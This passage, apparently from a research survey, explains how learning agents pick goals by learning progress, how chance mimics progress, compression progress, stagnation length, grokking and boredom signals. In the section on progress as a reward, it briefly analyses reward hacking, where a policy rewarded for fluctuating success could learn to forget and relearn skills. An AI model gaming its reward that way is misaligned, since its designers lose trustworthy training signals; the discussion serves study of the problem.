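The arm could reach less than a ninth of the area from which it chose goals. It first practised near its resting position, then for a period chose almost only unreachable goals. Its early splits of the goal area had produced large regions that were mostly unreachable but had thin reachable strips at their edges. Successes in those strips gave the regions a high average competence, which fell as the robot tried the rest. Because interest depended on the absolute value of the change in competence, this fall raised the regions' interest. Once the robot had split the regions more finely, competence in the unreachable ones stayed low and their interest dropped to zero. It then spent most of its time on goals it could reach. A physical arm with eight joints and imprecise motors found the limits of its reach after 57 goals.

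SAGG-RIAC worked in goal spaces up to about 100 times the size of the reachable area. At the upper end, Baranes and Oudeyer also had to make the robot abandon an attempt when several rounds of local exploration brought the hand no closer to the goal. In even larger spaces, SAGG-RIAC did worse than moving the joints at random, and they concluded that a person would still have to set rough limits on the goal space. When nearly every goal fails, estimated progress is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide the robot until the robot finds a region where its competence changes.

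Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, brought competence progress to an agent with a single neural-network policy for several types of goal, which they called modules. A simulated robot arm could learn to reach a point, push a cube, pick it up and place it, or stack it on another cube. In some experiments they added four or seven impossible modules, each of which asked the arm to push a randomly moving cube that it could not reach. The agent set aside a tenth of its episodes to test itself on random modules, and it compared windows of 300 results. It then chose module i with probability

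0.4 / N + 0.6 × |progress on i| / (sum of |progress| over all modules)

where N is the number of modules. It used the same probabilities to decide which module to train on when it replayed stored experience.

With four learnable modules and seven impossible ones, an agent choosing at random spends nearly two thirds of its practice on the impossible ones. CURIOUS practised them less, and its advantage over random choice grew as the number of impossible modules increased. It could not drop them because it still chose modules at random 40% of the time, which alone gives seven impossible modules about a quarter of the practice.

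That random share is useful because an agent may make little progress on a goal at first but learn it later. In an experiment without impossible modules, the agent showed little progress on picking and placing or on stacking for the first 35,000 episodes, though it later learned both. During that time, its progress estimates could not have distinguished these skills from impossible ones. An agent that abandoned every goal without progress would waste less time on impossible goals but would also miss skills it was not yet ready to learn.

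### Impossible tracks and a television

Both robots chose from a few modules or a low-dimensional space of positions. Portelas and colleagues applied the idea to obstacle courses that a program generates from two continuous settings, the height and spacing of stumps. Their method, ALP-GMM, chooses courses for a simulated walker. After each episode, it finds the most similar earlier course and records the absolute difference between the two episodes' rewards. It periodically groups the last 250 courses into clusters by their settings and this difference, then draws new courses mostly from the clusters with the largest average difference. It picks a fifth of the courses at random.

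To add more impossible tracks, the team raised the maximum stump height from 3 to 4 and then to 5. The share of a fixed set of test tracks that walkers mastered under ALP-GMM fell only from 39.6% to 38.6% and then 34.3%, averaged over 32 runs. Under random choice, the share was 18.2%, 17.4% and 12.6%. Under a version of the older region-splitting method, it fell from 32.1% to 20.5%.

In one typical run, ALP-GMM detected no progress on any track at first, focused on low, widely spaced stumps after 1,500 episodes, and had moved on to harder tracks by 15,000. Short-legged walkers, which could not cross most of the tracks, did better with a hand-made curriculum that started with the easiest ones. They mastered over 20% of the test tracks, compared with 14.9% under ALP-GMM.

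A distracting goal is harder to identify when the agent sees only images. In *GRIMGEP*, Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020) put a simulated agent in three rooms with 14 objects and a television that it could turn on. The screen showed one of 50,000 photographs and often changed to another. The agent picked images it had already seen as goals and tried to see them again. Goals that showed a particular photograph on the screen were almost impossible to reach but always looked new, so agents that chose goals for novelty kept picking them.

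GRIMGEP limits novelty-seeking to one part of the environment at a time. It uses a pretrained object detector to group images into clusters, then estimates absolute progress in each cluster by comparing earlier and later attempts. It rescores old attempts with the current similarity measure because that measure changes during training. The agent chooses a cluster, mainly by progress, and then chooses a novel goal within it.

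With a count-based novelty rule, the share of goals that showed the working television fell from 79.6% to 10.1%, and a score for ending up in front of the right objects rose from 0.15 to 0.48. With another novelty rule, Skewfit, the share fell from 45% to 10.1%. Kovač and colleagues also ran a version with the count-based rule that picked clusters at random. It avoided the television too, so most of the protection seems to have come from the clustering. Many of the early clusters showed a clock near the starting point, so random choice kept the agent looking at the clock, while choosing clusters by progress took it into the other rooms.

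### Forgetting and relearning in Minecraft

The largest of these experiments is the Minecraft study by Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI. They asked an agent to obtain one of 107 items on request, ranging from dirt to diamond tools. Many items require others first. For example, an agent needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone and a stone pickaxe to mine iron. The agent had five minutes for each request and earned one point if it succeeded. The researchers counted an item as learned once the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts. They had mistakenly left six impossible items in the list.

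| Training scheme | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Random requests | 17 |
| Random requests, fixed bonus for collecting any item | 43 |
| Random requests, bonus only for items not yet learned | 70 |
| Requests chosen by gains in success, same bonus | 79, with repeated losses |
| Requests chosen by change in either direction, same bonus | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from the bonuses. A fixed bonus helped the agent discover items it would rarely have found by following requests, but it also distracted the agent from difficult requests, because it could earn more by collecting familiar items. Removing the bonus for an item once the agent obtained it in more than 10% of attempts reduced this distraction and raised the total from 43 to 70. Choosing requests by learning progress then added about a dozen more.

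To measure progress, the scheduler (the part of the system that chose the requests) kept two running averages of success on each item. The slower one smoothed the faster one again, so it lagged behind, and the gap between them showed whether success was rising or falling. Before taking the difference, the scheduler transformed each average p:

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The function f gives more weight to early improvement. A rise in success rate from 10% to 20% increases f by 0.19, but a rise from 60% to 70% increases it by only 0.02. The scheduler then directed about 90% of requests to the 20% of items with the most progress.

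Counting only gains led to cycles of forgetting. If the agent got slightly better at finding saplings, for example, the scheduler would request them more often. The agent would then spend more time above ground and improve at other surface items, leading to still more surface requests. Meanwhile, it would forget how to obtain underground items, but this decline didn't affect the scheduler's choices because only improvements counted. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the number of learned items dropped sharply. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, success underground began to rise again, and the scheduler returned to those items. The agent recovered quickly, which suggests that its network had kept much of the skill.

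When the scheduler counted losses as well, it requested underground items more often as soon as success on them declined. The large cycles disappeared, and occasional practice was enough to maintain old skills. Kanitscheider and colleagues ran each scheme only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though they report little variation between runs. The difference between 79 and 82 items is too small to mean much, but the repeated collapses are more convincing.

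The six impossible items probably did little harm under either progress scheme. The agent never obtained them, so it never showed progress on them and never received the exploration bonus for them. The study did not test an item that the agent could obtain only by luck.

### The case for counting losses

Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that an agent should explore more when its performance gets worse. Performance can decline because the task has changed or because the agent is forgetting it, and in both cases more practice may help. Without the absolute value, learning progress is negative when performance declines, which drives the agent away from the task.

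In CURIOUS, Colas and colleagues let the arm learn four modules, then shifted its perception of one cube so that its success at pushing that cube collapsed. An agent that chose modules by absolute learning progress regained 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose at random. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the absolute value, because the experiment included no agent that counted only gains. Relearning the push is also a gain, so such an agent might have started later but still recovered faster than the random one.

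Chartouny and colleagues add evidence from people, including an experiment in which exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials after the task changed. But a person who simply responded to surprise would behave the same way, so this result does not show that people compute absolute progress.

Absolute progress also draws the agent's attention to a loss of skill only while the loss is happening. If the agent's success rate falls from 90% to zero and stays there, both windows eventually contain only failures, and progress returns to zero even though the agent has lost the skill. The agent then depends on random practice to discover whether it can relearn the skill.

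### How chance looks like progress

Taking the absolute value makes chance differences in success rate count as learning progress, a problem that doesn't arise with goals the agent always fails. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task by chance half the time, whatever it does. A single attempt has a variance of ½ × ½ = ¼, so the success rate over n attempts has a variance of 1/(4n). The difference between two independent windows of n attempts has twice that variance, 1/(2n). With 20 attempts per window, the variance is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.158.

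The difference is positive as often as it is negative, so it averages zero. Its absolute value does not. For a normally distributed quantity with a mean of zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, which gives

expected false progress ≈ √(2/π) × √(1/(2n)) = 1/√(πn) ≈ 0.126

The exact value, without the normal approximation, is 0.125. A skill that really improved by 0.126 per window would go from constant failure to constant success in about 160 attempts, whereas the chance task appears to improve at that rate indefinitely.

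For a task with a fixed success rate p, the same calculation gives false progress of 2√(p(1 − p)) / √(πn). The numerator is the measure of intermediate difficulty that the two language-model curricula use. So when an agent has stopped learning, absolute progress ranks tasks in the same order as those curricula do, with tasks that succeed half the time ranked highest. Impossible goals are an easy test for absolute progress because their success rate is zero, which makes the false progress zero too.

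Having the scheduler treat every decline as zero halves the problem, but the chance task still shows average progress of 0.063.

ALP-GMM is more exposed to luck because it takes the absolute difference between single episodes before averaging. If the reward were one for success and zero for failure, two attempts at a coin flip would differ half the time, so the average difference would stay at 0.5 however many pairs the teacher collected. Its good results on impossible tracks don't show how it would handle tracks where the outcome depends on luck.

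### Separating chance from learning

Longer windows reduce false progress, but halving it takes four times as many attempts. CURIOUS's windows of 300 attempts bring it down to about 0.033, and reaching 0.01 would take nearly 3,200 attempts per window. Long windows also delay the agent's response. Colas and colleagues say their moving averages make the agent persist with modules it has mastered and react late to ones it has just become able to learn.

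Kanitscheider and colleagues work out the best compromise for an agent that averages n attempts at each of two times, separated by an interval Δt:

squared error ≈ 2σ² / (nΔt²) + ¼c²Δt²

σ² is the variance of a single attempt, and c is the curvature of the success rate over time. The first term is noise, which dominates when the two times are close together. The second is the error from treating a curve as a straight line, and it grows with the interval. The best interval is (8σ²/(nc²))^¼, which is longer for noisier tasks and shorter for tasks whose success rate curves more sharply. However, the agent does not know c in advance. If a task's success rate is constant, c is zero and no interval is too long.

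An agent can also use its data more efficiently. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) fits a straight line to up to seven recent success rates for each task and uses the slope as the measure of progress. If attempts are spread evenly over time, the slope has about 13% less random error than a comparison between the first and second halves of the same attempts. *TransCurriculum* (2026), which trains walking robots, subtracts a running average of past reward from the latest reward. This reduces the noise from past rewards but not from the latest one. Both measures can be positive or negative, so noise averages out over time, but taking the absolute value would bring the false progress back.

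Better estimates of competence may not change how the agent spends its time. Suppose an agent with CURIOUS's selection rule has five modules. It has mastered two, two are impossible, and it succeeds at the fifth by chance half the time. Only the fifth module's measured success rate changes, so that module gets all of the 60% of practice that depends on progress, plus a fifth of the 40% assigned at random, or 68% in total. Measuring over longer windows shrinks the false progress but not the module's share of practice, because the rule divides each module's progress by the total for all modules.

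A threshold removes most false progress by treating small changes as zero. For example, an agent might ignore any difference of fewer than seven successes between two windows of 20 attempts. A coin-flip task would then meet the threshold only about 4% of the time. But the threshold also removes much of the real progress. A skill rising steadily from zero to 100% over 160 attempts would meet it in only about one comparison in ten when halfway there.

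A significance test adjusts the threshold to the noise in each task. After 20 straight failures, five successes in the next 20 attempts reach the usual 5% level in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two success rates. The change must be bigger near a 50% success rate, where chance differences are larger. The test's sensitivity to early successes is useful for open-ended agents because new skills usually start from constant failure. Repeated testing still produces false alarms, and an agent with a hundred tasks decided by chance would have several that looked promising at any moment. The agent could require a second significant change in the same direction before committing much time to a task. If no task passes, it has grounds to look for new goals instead of dividing its time according to noise.

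All these methods need enough attempts at each goal, or at a group of similar goals, to estimate a success rate. Kanitscheider and colleagues suggest that a network could estimate progress when there are too many tasks to track separately. MAGELLAN later took this approach with language-model agents.

### Progress as a sampling weight and as a reward

In CURIOUS and the Minecraft study, learning progress affects how often the agent practises each goal, but the policy earns no reward for changing its own success rate. CURIOUS gives its policy a reward of 0 when it meets the goal and −1 when it does not. The Minecraft agent earns a point for delivering the item and a separate bonus for exploration.

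Hou and colleagues use progress in prediction as a reward, so their policy learns to take actions that increase it. If a designer rewarded the absolute value of competence progress in the same way, the policy would be rewarded for making its success rate fluctuate, even by forgetting and relearning a skill.

False progress has different effects when it guides a scheduler and when it rewards the policy. A scheduler that overrates a coin-flip task wastes practice time on it, but the policy is still trained only to win the task. When false progress is a reward, training also strengthens any behaviour that produces more of it, which is reward hacking in the terms used earlier for the four traps.

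A scheduler can also learn to maximise a signal, so the choice of signal matters. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) compares ways of choosing among 20 skills. The agent's reward for practising a skill depended on how well a second network could recognise which skill it was performing. An older method, VIC, also used this reward to choose skills, and its choices collapsed to a handful because skills that were already easy to recognise earned the most reward. Lintunen and colleagues instead chose skills by improvement in recognition, while keeping the original reward for the policy. Their choices did not collapse across five runs in each of three simulated environments. Their measure counts declines in recognition as negative progress, and they leave absolute progress for future work.

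An agent can still fixate when progress is kept out of the policy's reward. The Minecraft agent that counted only gains as progress had no incentive to forget underground items, but it still spent long periods on the surface. The scheduler's requests changed the agent's success rates, and those changes determined the next requests.

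## Can compression progress tell an agent when to give up?

An agent that tracks its progress measures zero progress both on an activity it has exhausted and on one where it is about to start making progress. To decide when to give up, it needs to predict what further effort will bring. One theory of such predictions measures progress by the number of bits an agent needs to describe its experience.

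### Bits for the model and bits for the data

The description length of a set of observations is the number of bits it takes to write them down with the help of a model, including the bits for the model itself:

description length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

A more complex model reduces the total description length only if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds in describing the model. The lower limit is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, which is the length of the shortest program that prints them. No general method can compute this length, but the combined size of any compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper bound.

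In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the bits it saves. The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations, while a compressor keeps looking for a shorter description of it. When the compressor improves, the agent receives

compression progress = bits for the history with the old compressor − bits for the same history with the new one

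Newton's law of gravity is Schmidhuber's example of a large saving, because a few symbols shorten the record of every falling object.

Suppose an agent has stored 1,000 binary observations from each of several sources. A program that copies out stored data takes 20 bits, and an instruction to repeat something takes 40.

| Observations | Before learning (model + data) | After learning (model + data) | Reward |
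|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros, already understood | 40 + 0 | 40 + 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin flips, no pattern found | 20 + 1,000 | 20 + 1,000 | 0 |
| Fair coin flips, memorised | 20 + 1,000 | 1,020 + 0 | 0 |
| A 50-bit pattern repeated 20 times | 20 + 1,000 | 90 + 0 | 930 |

An agent in a dark room sees something like a string of zeros, and an agent watching static sees something like a series of coin flips. Neither agent can learn to compress what it sees any further, so Schmidhuber calls both inputs boring. A repeating pattern allows better compression once, when the agent discovers it, and is then as boring as the zeros.

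An agent that measures learning progress by scoring its model on data it has just seen can gain up to 1,000 bits by memorising the flips. Compression progress cancels that gain because it also counts the 1,000 bits that memorising them adds to the model.

This protection depends on counting the model's bits properly, which is hard for a neural network. Its file is the same size before and after training, so if the agent counts only file size, memorising adds nothing to the total and the protection is lost. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point to an approximation called prequential coding, in which the agent encodes each observation with the model as it stood before training on that observation, then adds up the bits used. The coin learner that collected about nine bits of learning progress over a thousand flips would need about 1,005 bits to encode a balanced run this way. Storing the flips directly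 takes 1,000 bits, so the learner has compressed nothing.

Recompressing the entire history after each improvement takes a lot of computation, and the reward may arrive long after the actions that led to it. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) still proposes rewarding improvement in compression, minus a penalty for computation.

A reward of zero may also mean that the compressor is too weak. A weak compressor would fail to find the pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can generate them. The opposite error is also possible, since an agent might earn reward for progress by decoding data it had encrypted itself.

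### Information gain as a reward

Information gain can also serve as a reward. After each observation, the agent receives the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its new and old beliefs about which explanation of the world is right:

information gain = sum over explanations of new belief × log₂(new belief / old belief)

The coin in the earlier example is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the first flip lands tails, the probability that the coin is fair rises from one half to one, a gain of exactly one bit. If it lands heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises only to two thirds, a gain of about 0.08 bits. Tails comes up a quarter of the time, so the expected gain is the 0.31 bits calculated earlier.

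*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that this reward tends to zero as data accumulate, even in a noisy world, provided the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. But the decline can be slow. For one standard type of model, the paper derives a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/a)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of dimensions and a the smoothness of the world's dynamics. With eight dimensions and a smoothness of two, halving the reward takes 64 times as much data.

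Exact updating is impractical for large neural networks, so researchers approximate it. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave every weight in the world model a mean and a spread instead of a single value. The agent's exploration reward was an estimate of how far each new observation would shift these distributions. In simulated control tasks with rare rewards, this agent did much better than agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions. Those agents almost never reached the goal. Houthooft and colleagues also divided each exploration reward by a typical recent value. The scaled rewards can be used to tell which activity is most informative, but not whether any activity is still worth the time.

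Ensemble disagreement is another approximation. Caron and colleagues show that if several models represent the agent's range of beliefs, the expected information gain equals the divergence between the models' predictions, which the agent can calculate before it acts. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to imagined plans of about 15 steps. At each step it subtracts the disagreement that earlier steps would already account for, so the agent gains nothing by planning to investigate the same thing repeatedly.

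On three grid-world tasks with a noisy TV, only the new method and plain disagreement kept succeeding. Five other methods, including random network distillation and surprise on learned features, dropped to almost no successes. The two successful methods are immune to such noise only if their models come to agree about it, and the three models that Kim and colleagues trained never did, so Joseph and colleagues overstate the case when they call both methods immune by construction. On one of the tasks without noise, agents given a bonus for visiting varied states had about twice as many successes as agents using the new method. Still, these results are an improvement on 2022, when the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* concluded that information gain remained hard to estimate and use in difficult tasks.

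Houthooft and colleagues show that, if an agent updates its beliefs perfectly, compression progress is the same divergence as information gain with the old and new beliefs swapped. They found no significant difference between the two in their experiments, because the two are nearly equal when beliefs change only slightly. If the coin lands heads, for example, information gain is 0.082 bits and compression progress is 0.085 bits. If it lands tails, information gain is one bit but compression progress is infinite, because the old belief gave a probability of one half to a coin that could never land tails.

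A perfect Bayesian reasoner gains information only from new observations, whereas a compressor can find a shorter description of old data by computing for longer. Learning progress can also come from more training on old data, but it doesn't account for model size and depends on the designer's choice of performance measure.

### Stagnation length

An agent can measure its progress only after it has done the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define how interesting something is as the compression progress the agent can expect from further effort. They then ask whether past progress predicts that future progress.

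The analysis begins with a complexity profile, which gives, for each running time, the length of the shortest program that prints a string of bits within that time. With very little time, the shortest program copies the string out. As the limit rises, shorter but slower programs become available, and the length falls towards the Kolmogorov complexity in steps, each of which counts as a breakthrough. The string consists of the agent's compressed history with the new object attached, so an object also counts as interesting if it helps the agent compress what it already knows.

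The proofs use a related profile in which the complexity of the model replaces running time. If a model with one more bit merely memorises one more bit of data, the total description length stays the same. A drop means that the larger model has captured some structure. The stagnation length is t − m, where m is the model complexity at the last drop and t is the complexity that the agent has reached without another. The central result is

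chance of another drop ≈ 2^−(t − m)

The proof counts strings. Suppose the best description so far takes 100 bits and the last drop came at a model complexity of 20. If there are no more drops, 20 bits describe all the structure and the other 80 are random, so about 2⁸⁰ strings fit the record. A string with a later drop has more structure and fewer random bits, so there are fewer such strings. If the agent has reached a complexity of 30, about 2⁷¹ strings have a drop still to come, counting every place where the last one could fall. If all strings are equally likely, the chance of another drop is about one in 500.

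If the agent reaches 40 without a drop, only about 2⁶¹ such strings remain, and the chance of a later drop is about one in 500,000. The last ten units of stagnation have cut that chance by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. If a drop does come, it will probably come soon. By the same formula, half of the remaining chance lies in the next unit and 99.9% in the next ten.

These calculations leave out an error term in the exponent that can grow with the logarithm of the string's length. For a string of a million bits, that logarithm is about 20, and an error of 20 in the exponent would change the chance by a factor of a million. The formula therefore describes a trend over long stagnation, but the odds it gives after a short stall are unreliable.

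### Which strings does the agent expect?

The calculation above uses the length prior, which gives all strings of the same length the same probability, as if a monkey had typed them. Under the algorithmic prior, the monkey types programs, so strings that short programs can print are more likely. The speed prior also penalises running time, and an explanation that takes twice as long to run gets half the weight. For the same example at a complexity of 40, the formulas give these results:

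| Prior | Chance of another drop | Expected final length if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 1 in 500,000 | 98 bits |
| Algorithmic | about 1 in 9,000 | 70 bits |
| Speed | close to zero | about 70 bits |

Under the algorithmic prior, another drop is 59 times as likely as under the length prior, and the expected saving from such a drop is 15 times as large, so the expected progress is almost 900 times as large. This makes sense, since a world generated by short programs should contain more hidden structure than one generated by random typing.

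The exact factors are less certain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare the two priors by treating the unknown error terms as identical and cancelling them. But the priors weight the possible continuations differently, so the error terms may differ by as much as the factors. The counting results behind the two-bit saving under the length prior are also not precise to within two bits.

### How long is one unit?

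Stagnation length has no fixed equivalent in seconds or training steps. To convert model complexity into running time, the theory uses the Busy Beaver function, the longest time any program of a given length can run before halting. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In its best-known version, which measures program size by the internal states of a simple machine instead of bits, the maximum is 107 steps for four states and 47,176,870 for five. An agent that has trained for a thousand steps without progress cannot work out how many units of stagnation that represents.

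The conversion also weakens the case for giving up, because the Busy Beaver function grows so fast that multiplying the running time by a million will usually add very little to the stagnation length. Under the length and algorithmic priors, the predicted chance of another drop therefore falls extremely slowly with the number of steps. Taken literally, the theorem gives an agent almost no reason to stop after any stall of realistic length.

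The speed prior suggests a more usable rule, which is to judge a stall by how many times the agent has doubled its effort since the last improvement. Each doubling of running time halves an explanation's weight, so a stall from step 1,000 to step 2,000 would lower the agent's expectations about as much as one from step one million to step two million. *Driven by Compression Progress* offers a performance measure with the same trade-off, in which saving one bit counts as much as halving the running time. How good the rule is depends on whether explanations that are quick to compute are more likely to be true in the agent's world.

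### Tests in ordinary running time

Herrmann and Schmidhuber looked for the same pattern on a realistic time scale. They ran every program up to a certain length in three simple systems, each of which can in principle carry out any computation:

| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Rules repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end | about 120 million |
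| Rule 110 | A row of 512 cells updates according to each cell's neighbours | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A minimal programming language, here with seven instructions | about 2.3 billion |

The researchers ran each program for up to 100,000 steps. When several programs with different running times produced the same output, they could see how much shorter the shortest available program became with more time. They then averaged the remaining progress over outputs, weighting the outputs by each prior.

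In all three systems, the longer an output had gone without improvement, the less progress remained on average. Recent progress was the strongest sign of further progress under the algorithmic prior. The speed prior was less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly and the two priors gave similar results.

The step limit may account for part of this decline. The experiments ignored any shorter program that needed more than 100,000 steps, so an output that had stalled until close to the limit had little chance to improve. The programs also had at most 11 Brainfuck instructions, which leaves little room for a long series of discoveries. The experiments support the claim that progress becomes less likely after a stall, but they do not test the exponential formula, whose units are not steps.

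### Recent progress or large progress?

In the theory, the size and number of past drops hardly matter once each drop is large enough to register. Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast this with methods that rank tasks by the size of recent progress, including those of Baranes and Oudeyer and of Kanitscheider and colleagues. Suppose one task saved 500 bits ten units ago and another saved 50 bits one unit ago. A method that compares savings over a window covering both drops would choose the first task. Judged by stagnation length, the second task is about 500 times as likely to improve again.

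The two approaches differ less in practice than in this example, because an improvement stops counting once it leaves the window. But ranking by recency is more vulnerable to chance. The description length of fixed data falls only when the compressor improves, whereas a success rate can also rise by luck, and each lucky run would reset the stagnation length to zero. An agent that ranks by recency would therefore need something like the significance test described for competence progress.

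### When the breakthrough comes late

The theorems allow for late breakthroughs. Every possible profile has strings that follow it closely, so some strings stall for a long time before a large drop. Such strings are rare under the priors, but the tasks an agent faces are not drawn at random from those priors. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect weather, living things and some mathematical objects to keep yielding discoveries at many levels. For these, a long record of progress should be a better guide to whether to continue than the time since the last discovery.

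Neural networks can also improve late in training, a phenomenon called grokking. Researchers first reported it in 2022, in small networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. A network soon gets all its training examples right but does badly on new ones. It then abruptly starts getting the new ones right too, sometimes thousands of training steps later. An agent that judged progress by training error would have given up long before then.

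In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured description length during such runs. They removed as much detail from each network's weights as they could while barely changing its error, then compressed what was left. Complexity rose as the networks memorised their examples. It later fell as networks trained with regularisation, which discourages needlessly complex solutions, began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation stayed complex and never generalised.

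Description length can distinguish these two cases, but training error cannot, because both networks already fit their examples. The bits for the data are close to zero in both, but the bits for the model fall only in the regularised network. An agent rewarded for compression progress could therefore keep earning reward after its training error stopped improving. However, it might get little warning that generalisation was coming, since complexity falls around when generalisation appears, and the agent would have to keep compressing its own network to notice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes the related point that the suddenness of grokking often depends on the chosen measure, and that better measures should reveal steadier improvement.

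The length of the stall depends on the learner as well as the task. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove for a simple kind of regression that training settings can lengthen the delay or eliminate it, and their experiments show similar behaviour in neural networks. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds that the starting weights, the strength of the pattern and the amount of data also matter. In that paper's simplified setting, grokking can occur without weight decay, a common form of regularisation, so learners trained without it do not always stay stuck like the networks of DeMoss and colleagues. An agent that has stalled may therefore do better to change how it learns than to wait or give up.

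Reinforcement learning can produce an even less promising plateau, in which the agent fails even on its training problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that language models from two families made little progress for a long time, then quickly learned to solve their training problems. The tasks included writing small programs and simulating bouncing balls. In one case, however, continuing to train after the breakthrough eventually made performance collapse.

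*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, when a model trains on a mixture of short and long problems, reward on the longer ones stays near zero for an extended period and then rises quickly to mastery. During the plateau, practice on shorter problems continues to strengthen skills that the longer ones require, even after success on the shorter ones has stopped rising. A scheduler that ranked problems by progress would detect no progress on either kind at that point, and might cut back the practice that was preparing the model to solve the longer problems.

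## What is a boredom signal, and what has it done in agents?

A boredom signal is an internal quantity that lowers the value of an agent's current activity when that activity stops yielding information or progress. It lets an estimate that further progress is unlikely affect the agent's behavior, by making the agent more likely to move on. This definition is functional and does not imply that the agent feels anything.

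### A push without a direction

Boredom drives an agent away from its current activity without directing it to another, while curiosity draws it towards something specific. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for a particular dish. In their account, curiosity comes from a gap in a person's knowledge, while boredom comes from surroundings that supply too little information, largely regardless of what the person knows.

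The supply of usable information depends on the observer as well as the surroundings. An empty room offers little information, and static offers plenty that nobody can decode. Seiler and Dan report that people find both monotony and randomness boring, and they describe boredom as a safeguard against stagnation.

However, boredom can lead to worse behavior if it pushes an agent to do something else without indicating what. In experiments that Seiler and Dan review, bored people chose to look at disturbing pictures or receive electric shocks. Other studies link boredom to gambling on devices such as slot machines, which resemble a noisy TV because their outcomes are unpredictable. Artificial agents may have a similar weakness. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that agents trained with random network distillation tend to take more risks once they have used up the easy intrinsic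 rewards.

### The cost of staying

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, treat boredom as a measure of what a person gives up by staying. In their model, an activity is worth

value = expected reward + value of information

where the value of information is how much the activity is expected to improve later choices. The agent should leave when another activity has a higher total. Boredom can therefore grow even if nothing about the current activity changes.

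Their example has two options. Option A always gives one point. Option B starts at zero, and at every step its reward rises or falls by one with equal probability. B's expected reward stays at zero, so an agent that tries it once gives up one point on average. But B may have risen above A, in which case the agent can switch to it. After four steps without checking B, the chance to switch adds an average of 0.44 points to each later step. After 16 steps, it adds 1.17. An agent with enough time left should therefore try B eventually and, if B is worse, return to A until its uncertainty about B grows again. The model also accounts for an earlier finding that people explore more in longer games, where they have more chances to use what they learn.

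Under this definition, a task that is too easy and a task with purely random results are both boring, because neither improves later choices. But the exact value of information is usually too hard to compute. A common substitute is √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the total number of trials and nᵢ is the number spent on option i. This formula depends only on trial counts, so it falls just as quickly on a learnable task as on a random one.

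### Avoiding the monotonous button

In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (Seiler, Dan and colleagues, 2022), people chose repeatedly between two buttons, neither of which brought any reward or penalty. In the main condition, one button always showed the same picture, and the other drew from a set of 449. A second version used spoken words instead. Within a few dozen trials, participants were choosing the varied button about 80% of the time. People who reported more boredom avoided monotony more strongly, though the correlation was modest (0.32 in a group of 53).

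Another experiment, with 148 people, varied the size of both sets. People preferred variety more strongly when choosing between eight pictures and one than between 64 and eight. In both cases, a random draw from the larger set carries three more bits of entropy than a draw from the smaller one. But someone who has seen only a few pictures from each set will have met few repeats in either the 64 or the eight, so the two sets will have seemed similarly varied. The entropy of the pictures a person had seen was a major predictor of their next choice.

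The experiment does not show that people were avoiding a lack of learning. The varied button resembles the television whose channels change at random, so an agent that seeks surprise would choose it too. Variety also did not prevent boredom. Among 201 participants across the experiments, average boredom ratings rose from 35% of the scale before the task to 91% after it, although some rounds offered no varied option.

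### Low surprise or low progress

Boredom first appeared in reinforcement learning with a reward for surprise. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) expected the agent to get bored as its predictions improved. Later that year, he replaced surprise with learning progress as the reward.

In both systems, an activity becomes boring when its reward falls to zero or, with learning progress, below zero. Neither has a separate boredom mechanism. The agent doesn't stop the activity immediately, because it acts on a running estimate of each action's value. With a learning rate of 0.1, that estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, so it halves after about seven unrewarded attempts if nothing valuable follows the action. How long the agent continues therefore depends partly on the learning rate, which the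 designer may have chosen for other reasons.

The two signals have different effects on an agent watching a noisy TV. Suppose one agent gets bored when its average surprise over the last 100 predictions is below one bit, and another gets bored when that average has fallen by less than 0.1 bits from the 100 predictions before.

| Activity | Earlier surprise (bits) | Recent surprise (bits) | Bored by low surprise? | Bored by low progress? |
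|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered game | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Television static | 8.0 | 8.0 | No | Yes |
| Puzzle the agent is learning | 3.5 | 3.0 | No | No |
| Hard puzzle, no progress yet | 5.0 | 5.0 | No | Yes |

A boredom signal triggered by low surprise makes an agent leave a game it has mastered, but not random static, which stays unpredictable. If low learning progress triggers the signal instead, the agent leaves both, but it also leaves a hard puzzle that it might still learn to solve.

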